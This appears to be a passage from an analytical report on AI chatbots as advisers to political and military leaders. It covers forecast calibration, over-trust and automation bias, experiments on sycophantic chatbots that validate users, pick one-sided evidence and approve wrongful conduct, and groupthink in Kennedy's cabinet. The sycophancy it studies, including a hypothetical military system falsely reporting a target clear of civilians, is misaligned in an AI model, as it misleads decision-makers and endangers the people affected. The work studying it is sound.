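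## Stated confidence, real accuracy and over-trust

An office can remove much of the opportunity for flattery by asking neutral questions and showing the leader every answer, but the answers may still be overconfident. The office can detect this only by comparing many forecasts with what happened, because a single forecast of 90% isn't necessarily wrong when the event doesn't happen.

### How to score a forecaster

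The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only whether the stated probabilities match reality. It sorts forecasts into bands, such as 70 to 80%, and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of those events that happened:

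ECE = sum over the bands of (share of all forecasts in the band) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Here are four imaginary advisers forecasting the same ten events.

| Adviser | Forecast for five events, four of which happened | Forecast for five events, one of which happened | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
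| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The undecided adviser has a perfect ECE but is useless, so a low ECE means little without a good Brier score. ECE also doesn't show whether an adviser is overconfident or underconfident, and here the timid adviser has a worse ECE than the overconfident one.

Counting right and wrong predictions would not distinguish the first three advisers, because they all favor the same outcome for every event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this point about forecasts of 55% and 95%. The difference between their stated probabilities matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If a failed raid would do nine times as much harm as a successful one would do good, a commander should order it only when the chance of success is above 90%. The overconfident adviser's forecast of 95% would lead the commander to order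 the raid even though the true chance of success, 80%, is below that threshold.

### Facts, asked once and asked repeatedly

Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* describes a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but they did worse when the user opened with "I believe that".

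A model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%. The same models solved every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to solve the questions but did not do so consistently.

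Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Even so, a briefing of 20 facts, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, has only a 54% chance of being free of errors. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An office should therefore be more careful with a chatbot's reading of a map or satellite photograph than with its summary of a report.

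One good answer from a chatbot shows that it can answer well, but not how reliably it does so. Asking again in different words is an easy check, because a changed answer shows that the first was unreliable, though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

### Forecasts of world events

Leaders mostly need to know what will happen next, and even the best models are often unsure about that. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. One question was whether Britain's economy would grow faster in the second quarter than the 0.6% initially reported for the first quarter.

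GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were similarly accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18. Their expected calibration error (ECE) differed more, at 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus, so Opus's probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. With 287 questions spread over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 or 0.06 by chance. Astra's calibration was therefore about as good as this test can detect, while chance probably doesn't explain all of Opus's error. The published figures don't show whether Opus was too sure or too cautious.

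Astra was well calibrated but not very informative. It was the most accurate of the eight models, yet its squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50%, with or without searching. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a calibrated adviser does worse than a constant 50% when events go against the odds, as happens to the one in the table on two events out of ten.

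Human experts no longer forecast clearly better than the best AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081 (lower is better). These scores aren't comparable with Astra's because ForecastBench uses different questions. By July 2026 several AI systems had drawn level with superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of professionals beat the ten best bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero, according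 to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices they see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price it was given. The superforecasters had not beaten the market price either.

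Copying market prices is unlikely to fully explain the models' accuracy. When Wang, Wang and Deng blocked prediction-market sites, six of their eight models still came within three points of the market on a 100-point scale. The comparison covered only 54 questions, and news articles may have mentioned some prices. Even so, a leader's staff would be wrong to assume that such a model forecasts worse than their in-house experts.

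### Why crises are the hardest case

These results come from questions that suit testing, which rarely arise in a crisis. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of past interest-rate decisions, but very few nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged fire. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench leaves out the new geopolitical situations and problems with little data that its own clients ask about.

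Searching the news made every model more accurate overall, but in geopolitics it helped little and often hurt. Kimi K3 lost almost 5 points there on the 100-point scale. Wang, Wang and Deng suggest that early coverage of an open dispute is mostly commentary and rival predictions. They also found cases in which models gave a specific but unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement. Trusting official statements over unofficial reports could be just as dangerous in a crisis, because governments sometimes lie. When the public consensus was wrong, searches returned that consensus and the models treated the few dissenting views as remote possibilities, which is much the same mistake Israel's Military Intelligence made in 1973.

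Leaders also get too little feedback to detect an overconfident adviser. An adviser that always claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of being right in five crises out of five, compared with 59% for a calibrated adviser. Five successes in a row therefore multiply the odds that the adviser is calibrated by only 3.5, and many leaders never face five comparable crises.

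People often cannot agree on whether a forecast was right. If an adviser puts the chance of an attack at 90%, the leader mobilises the army and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack. Wang, Wang and Deng dropped questions whose outcome they could not establish. That is the right way to build a test, but the resulting calibration scores cover few of the judgements that historians will continue to dispute.

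### How a reader gets the wrong idea

A language model's internal probabilities can contain useful information about its reliability that its written answer leaves out. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can read off the probability it gave to its chosen answer, but the user normally sees only the prose.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these internal probabilities with readers' impressions. About 300 American adults saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the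 time. Guessing would give 50%. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers called the mismatch between what models know and what people think they know "the calibration gap".

Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for leaders because a chatbot can produce a page of orderly reasoning for a bad answer as easily as for a good one. A long, detailed memo from a human adviser is at least a sign that somebody spent time on the question.

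Readers trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the over-trust. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and readers used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally overestimate their accuracy. The models are also old. But newer models still answer in fluent prose, and an aide who cuts a caveat to save space does the same damage that such cuts did in the summaries before the Iraq war.

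Better caveats did not improve the readers' own answers. Most readers lacked specialist knowledge, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but not give a better one. A minister who knows that an answer is doubtful is in a stronger position, because they can call an expert or postpone the decision.

### The rules for human analysts

American intelligence agencies have tried to solve the same problem by standardising the words they use for probability. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives analysts two sets of terms for seven ranges of probability.

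| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The scale stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no equivalent of Tony Blair's "beyond doubt". Under the directive, analysts should also not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, which rules out always answering 50%.

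Analysts may state, separately from a probability, their confidence in the basis for a judgement, such as the quality of the sources. Someone who has inspected a coin and someone who knows nothing about a dispute might both say 50%, but only the first has good grounds for it. Under ICD 203, an analyst must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

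Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion between them. The National Intelligence University reviewed the practice in a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024. It found that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels, that agencies based them on different criteria and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. The university also noted that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense, such as claiming with low confidence that an invasion is almost certain.

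Most chatbots do not follow even these imperfect rules unless told to. The model in AlgorithmWatch's email test attached "Medium confidence" to two opposite conclusions, and neither office could tell from the label how likely the conclusion was to be right or what it was based on. A leader's staff could ask for a numerical probability, then separately for the evidence behind it and for what would change it. This makes the answer easier to check and to score later, but it does not make the number correct, and "87%" from a badly calibrated model may be more persuasive than "likely".

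### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

A leader may believe a confident answer that doesn't deserve to be believed. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested this on nearly 300 executives and managers. The participants looked at recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to consult ChatGPT and half to discuss the question in small groups. Dataconomy reports that the ChatGPT group was told not to talk to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

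People who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who had talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about confidence than about accuracy. Every forecast concerned Nvidia's share price over one month, so accuracy was tested against a single outcome, and a sudden jump in the price could have made the optimists the better forecasters. The later price could not have affected the increase in confidence. The design also can't separate the effect of having a chatbot from the effect of having no colleagues to argue with.

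The optimism may have come from the model. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend past trends too far, expect returns that are too high and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who believed such a forecast would become more hopeful and more certain even if the model did not flatter them.

### Automation bias

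Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking the situation calls for. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants performed an identification task and could get help from a human or an AI, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

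People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. The task's difficulty and the way the helper was described also affected the results.

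If the same pattern holds for leaders, a minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may be at greater risk than one who has never used one. The study can't establish that, because it compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Its participants were also members of the public, who had no staff to check the answers and weren't making decisions that put troops at risk.

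Professional experience does not seem to protect people fully from over-trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. It concluded that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it. These systems mostly carried out or recommended narrow tasks. A chatbot also gives reasons for its advice, which could help a careful user find a mistake or make a careless user more confident in bad advice.

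The later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. On that view, fear of having no time to do anything else may lead a government to rely on a machine, even if its officers understand the risk.

### How flattery could build trust across an army

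In *Digital Yes-Men*, Jonathan Kwik (2025), a researcher in international law, argues that a sycophantic military AI aggravates the user's existing biases in the short term and leads the organisation to trust the system too much in the long term. His institute, the Asser Institute, gives an example in a piece also titled *Digital yes-men*, in which a system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there.

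The argument is theoretical, but some arithmetic makes the second stage plausible. Officers often have to judge a system before they know how events turned out, and the obvious test is whether its answers match their own views. Suppose an officer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an honest system is right on 80%, with independent errors. They will agree only 62% of the time, while a system that echoes the officer will agree every time but be right only 70% of the time. An army that relied on its officers' impressions would therefore prefer the worse system.

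Such trust is hard to reverse once staff have reorganised their work around AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how military users hand technical and tactical details to AI to concentrate on strategic choices. Officers who no longer handle those details may lose the skill to notice errors in them.

Kwik thinks developers can reduce sycophancy but never eliminate it, so militaries also need to train users. Commanders would learn that the problem exists and practise avoiding wording that triggers agreement. He also proposes that militaries develop tools and procedures for when sycophancy occurs anyway.

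The advice on wording has decent support, since the UK AI Security Institute found much less sycophancy in answers to questions than in answers to statements of belief. It is less clear that awareness helps. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve also describes what happens as people learn, a one-day course might teach sceptics just enough to make them over-trust the system. A better course would test accuracy instead of agreement. Officers would repeatedly record their own judgement, see the system's answer and then find out which was right, in exercises where the instructors know the correct answer.

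### Ignoring a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A guest in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) lists both this and automation bias as dangers of military AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, so a leader might accept a chatbot's advice on a speech but reject its advice on a war.

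Ignoring an honest adviser's objections can do as much harm as over-trust. If half of all plans are good and the adviser is right 80% of the time, 80 of every 100 plans it rejects are bad, and a leader who ignores the objections will go ahead with all 80.

There is some evidence that people who override a machine do worse than if they had accepted its answer. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. But the participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the finding may not apply to a general or a diplomat.

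Experts can be right to stick to their judgement. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the central bank had not signalled a stop, and that they were correct. An AI system that relied on market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. Good Judgment chose this example to make its case, so it shows that experts can beat market prices but not how often they do.

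A leader who discovers that a chatbot flatters should not discount everything it produces, because its objections are no less valuable. Algorithm aversion is most likely to hurt a leader who accepts the chatbot's support and remembers its unreliability only when it disagrees.

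## What agreeable advice does to one person's judgement

An agreeable chatbot does harm only if its answer changes what a person believes or does. Four research groups have measured such changes in members of the public. Three found that a chatbot's agreement makes people more confident, and sometimes less fair or less accurate. The fourth tested the widest range of decisions and found that an ordinary chatbot tended to improve them, even though it favoured the user's side.

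### Personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people, mostly Reddit users, on 3,027 personal questions. It reports that the models approved of what the user had done or planned "49% more often than humans".

The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the counts behind it. Among answers that took a clear side, people approved in 39% and the models in 87% on average. The gap is about 48 points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people did. If the models had approved 49% more often, their rate would have been 58%.

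Both rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority for people and for every model. Counting all answers, people clearly approved about 12% of the time and the models about 25%. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers told one version to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and another to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Those who got the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13%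 more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

People trusted the advice less when they knew it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warmer tone also made no difference to their judgement. Fewer than 10% of the approving chatbot's replies raised the other person's point of view, and this omission may matter more.

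Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have no neutral comparison, and they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that approval and condemnation have different effects, but approval may not have left anyone worse off than no advice would have. The condemning chatbot could account for much of the difference. It also condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well, so refusing to apologise was not always a mistake.

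### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their views on gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare before and after a short chat. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups in the first two experiments. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another to one instructed to challenge them, and a third to an unmodified chatbot. The fourth talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

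The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones did the reverse. Validation also made people more likely to think themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A leader who reacted the same way would suspect a challenging adviser of bias and miss the bias in a validating one.

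The third experiment separated the effects of facts and praise. One-sided facts explained most of the change in people's views, while validation explained why they enjoyed the chat. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern when people asked about ranked-choice voting, which few of them knew well. Slanted information strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Removing compliments from a chatbot's answers would therefore leave most of its influence on people's views in place.

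### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how one-sided facts could mislead even a perfectly rational person. In their model, a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot supplies the kind of evidence that would be common if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this for a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule.

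Suppose some ministers each think it 60% likely that high prices caused a wave of protests and 40% likely that corruption did. Each minister names one cause and asks a chatbot to show them one interview with a protester. If prices are the cause, 80% of protesters complain mainly about prices, compared with 20% if corruption is. An honest chatbot picks an interview at random, while a sycophantic one picks as if the minister had named the true cause.

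| Chatbot | Case | Average belief in prices after one interview |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Prices are the true cause | 74% |
| Honest | Corruption is the true cause | 39% |
| Sycophantic | The minister named prices | 74% |
| Sycophantic | The minister named corruption | 39% |

The ministers' beliefs move towards the truth with the honest chatbot, but towards whatever each minister said first with the sycophantic one. If 60% of the ministers name prices and 40% name corruption, the average belief that prices are the cause stays at 60%, whatever the true cause is. Batista and Griffiths prove this result in general, and also show that someone who keeps receiving evidence chosen to fit the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

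The proof assumes that people name hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Leaders would probably always name the cause they thought more likely. In that case, all the ministers would name prices as the cause, and their average belief would rise to 74%, even if corruption were to blame.

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a puzzle based on one the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind it. GPT-5.1 then showed them further sequences over two more rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the rule.

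| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version, with instructions to be enthusiastic but none about which sequences to show, did no worse, at 11.8%. This again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than the praise.

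The differences in confidence are large and clear, although more people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. People given random sequences were clearly better at discovering the rule than those using the ordinary chatbot, but the advantage of contradicting people's guesses was only just significant. The puzzle was also a favourable test of the theory, because confirming examples mislead most when the true rule is broader than the obvious guess. No group worked without a chatbot. People tend to look for confirming examples on their own, as Wason found with the original puzzle, so GPT-5.1 may have made them no worse than they would have been alone.

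### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who decided alone. Its 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, most with real money at stake. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

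Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, talked to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chats lasted about three minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people's choices away from their leanings. Among people who decided alone, those who leaned towards a high answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a low one. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

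The more sycophantic chatbot drew 77% of its arguments from the user's side. With it, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than with no chat, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the moderating effect but did not make choices more extreme than they were with no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it also raised points that people had overlooked. Someone leaning towards a high answer has probably thought less about the reasons for a low one, so opposing arguments can be useful even when they are in the minority. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result well, because the effect depended on which arguments the chatbot raised.

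The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, where almost any disturbance pulls two opposed groups together. Using people's stated certainty about those choices instead reduced the effect to 0.13. This was still in the opposite direction from the prediction of 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed, who had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. Only 2.4% had predicted both that the chatbot would moderate choices and that sycophancy would work against this.

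### Do people want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the evidence for this last difference is weak. They more clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

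The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues offered people approval or condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered them the usual amount of agreement or a larger amount. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide.

To see how the market was changing, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but this bias had not grown significantly since 2024. Even if the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot.

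This is reassuring about ordinary products and economic questions, but it is weaker evidence about a system that a supplier adapts for one powerful customer, who may want more agreement than the average user does.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A condemning chatbot | Sense of being right, willingness to make amends | Personal quarrels |
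| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets, and a challenging chatbot | Attitudes and certainty | Divisive political issues |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random or contradicting examples | Solving a puzzle, confidence | Number sequences |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices, mostly for money | 30 economic and social tasks |

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the difference between the studies' findings. If Conlon and Schwardmann had tested only their two chatbots, they would have found a gap 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic one and might have concluded that sycophancy polarises people. Their group that decided alone shows that the more sycophantic chatbot merely failed to help. The quarrel and puzzle experiments had no such group, so their results could reflect either harm or a failure to help.

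The political experiments did have a baseline, a chat about pets, and validating chatbots made people more extreme than that chat did. But those chatbots had special instructions, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes. In both studies, extra sycophancy pushed people towards their own side, but it cancelled a benefit only on economic tasks, because there was none on politics. A likely reason for this difference is that most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion but have never thought about how to split a budget between two goods.

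The difference between beliefs and choices may matter less. People lose nothing by stating a more extreme opinion, whereas a bad choice in the economic tasks usually cost them money. But after talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also no more confident that their initial leaning was right, even though they would have lost no money by saying they were.

Pride may matter more, because admitting fault in a quarrel damages a person's self-image far more than making a poor forecast of an imaginary company's earnings does. Conlon and Schwardmann also expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

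### What carries over to leaders

None of these participants was making decisions for a state or an army. Most of the differences between them and a leader make the reassuring result less likely to apply to the leader.

If the ordinary chatbot helps by raising neglected points, it should help a leader less when competent advisers have already raised them. The leader would then gain little new information but would still receive the chatbot's support. The chatbot should help more when a leader's staff hide bad news, because even one that draws only 38% of its arguments from the other side would improve on advisers who offer none.

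A leader's opinions are also older and stronger. People in the economic tasks had formed their leanings a minute or two earlier, while a president may have held a view of a rival country for decades. Strong views are harder to change in either direction, so a short chat might do little. But a leader who already knows the arguments is more like the people who discussed abortion than those who worked out a tax bill, and on subjects like abortion, ordinary chatbots at best had no effect.

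No participant had made a public promise. The quarrel experiment is the closest parallel, because apologising means admitting a mistake to someone else. If approval has the same effect on a leader who has publicly committed to a policy, it could make it harder to back down. A leader facing a rival government also needs to consider the other side's point of view, which the approving chatbot seldom raised. Both parallels are suggestive at best, since a head of government has reasons to stand firm that are unrelated to self-image.

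Leaders often learn late, or never, whether advice was good, and the experiments provide little evidence about months of use under those conditions. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no change in the effect over ten tasks, but these took only about an hour. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found that sycophantic AI changed how they approached their closest relationships. That finding may not extend to aides, but a prime minister who came to find frank aides tiresome would lose a useful check on the chatbot.

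The rise in confidence is the most worrying result for leaders, because it occurred even where decisions improved. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their answers on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 more certain on the rest. Some of this added certainty was justified, since their answers had become more accurate. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. A leader who feels surer has less reason to ask for another opinion or delay an irreversible step, so greater certainty could do harm even when the chatbot has slightly improved the leader's first judgement.

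### The missing experiment

No one has yet run a comparable experiment on officials making work decisions. The test of executives who forecast Nvidia's share price came close, but it had no group that decided alone.

A better experiment would give ministers' deputies, senior officers or diplomats a series of realistic policy problems in their own field. Before getting any advice, these officials would record a preferred option and its probability of success. The researchers would then randomly assign them to decide alone, consult their staff, use an ordinary chatbot or use a more agreeable one. Some would first have to defend their preferred option in front of colleagues, to test the effect of commitment. The researchers would record each official's final choice and probability, and whether the official asked anyone else for a view. Some problems should have answers that become known later,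 so the researchers can tell justified confidence from overconfidence.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough officials. If each official made only one decision, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Few governments could provide that many senior decision-makers, so each participant would have to work through many problems. War colleges and crisis exercises already bring such people together for days at a time, so they are the most practical place to start.

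## Advice inside cabinets, staffs and closed regimes

Leaders seldom turn a chatbot's answer straight into an order. A plan usually goes through a cabinet, a command staff or a board first, and a colleague who spots the chatbot's mistake can stop the plan. This safeguard works only if the colleague speaks up and did not get their opinion from the same chatbot.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis (1971) asked how President John F. Kennedy's gifted advisers could have approved the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop looking realistically at the alternatives.

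Janis argued that people in a close group have less fear of punishment for disagreeing, but soften their criticism even in private thought because they have made loyalty to the group their own rule. They differ from yes-men, who know what they think and hide it for a reward. Such a group could therefore voice no dissent even if its leader promised never to punish it.

According to Esser's (1998) research review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis at first blamed groupthink on four conditions: a cohesive group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, and no methodical procedure for deciding. He later added similar outlooks among the members, high stress and low self-esteem.

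### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. Janis identified eight symptoms of groupthink in this and other failures. All the examples in the table come from the Bay of Pigs except the second, which comes from Lyndon Johnson's decisions on Vietnam.

| Symptom | Example |
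|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan had begun to leak |
| Explaining away warnings | Officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if it did not, another four weeks |
| Unquestioned morality | Kennedy let a sceptical senator, William Fulbright, address the group, then moved on without asking for reactions |
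| Stereotyped enemy | Advisers thought obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and at the decisive meeting did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, a known opponent of the plan |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings |
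| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence had widely differing assumptions about the plan and did not reveal them |
| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials |

In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He consulted much the same people, but this time they argued over several options, sometimes in separate subgroups. Kennedy stayed away from some discussions so that his view would not influence them. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

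Janis drew many of his remedies from this case and from the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. He advised leaders not to state a preference at the start. Several groups should work on the same question under different leaders, outside experts should challenge the members' views, and one member should act as devil's advocate. After a provisional decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting where all members air their remaining doubts.

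The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis make a useful comparison because the same people handled both, so a lack of talent cannot explain the earlier failure. But in 1962 the advisers remembered that failure, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war, so they had strong reasons to be careful whatever procedure they followed.

Esser reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley saw groupthink even in the successful handling of the missile crisis, which he divided into two decisions. He counts the first, the group's quick agreement that it needed a tough military response, as groupthink. The group took care only over the second, which military response to choose.

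### What later research changed

Philip Tetlock and four colleagues (1992) carried out what Esser calls the most ambitious historical test. They used books and articles about Janis's seven main cases and three others to describe how each group had worked. They then compared each description with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making.

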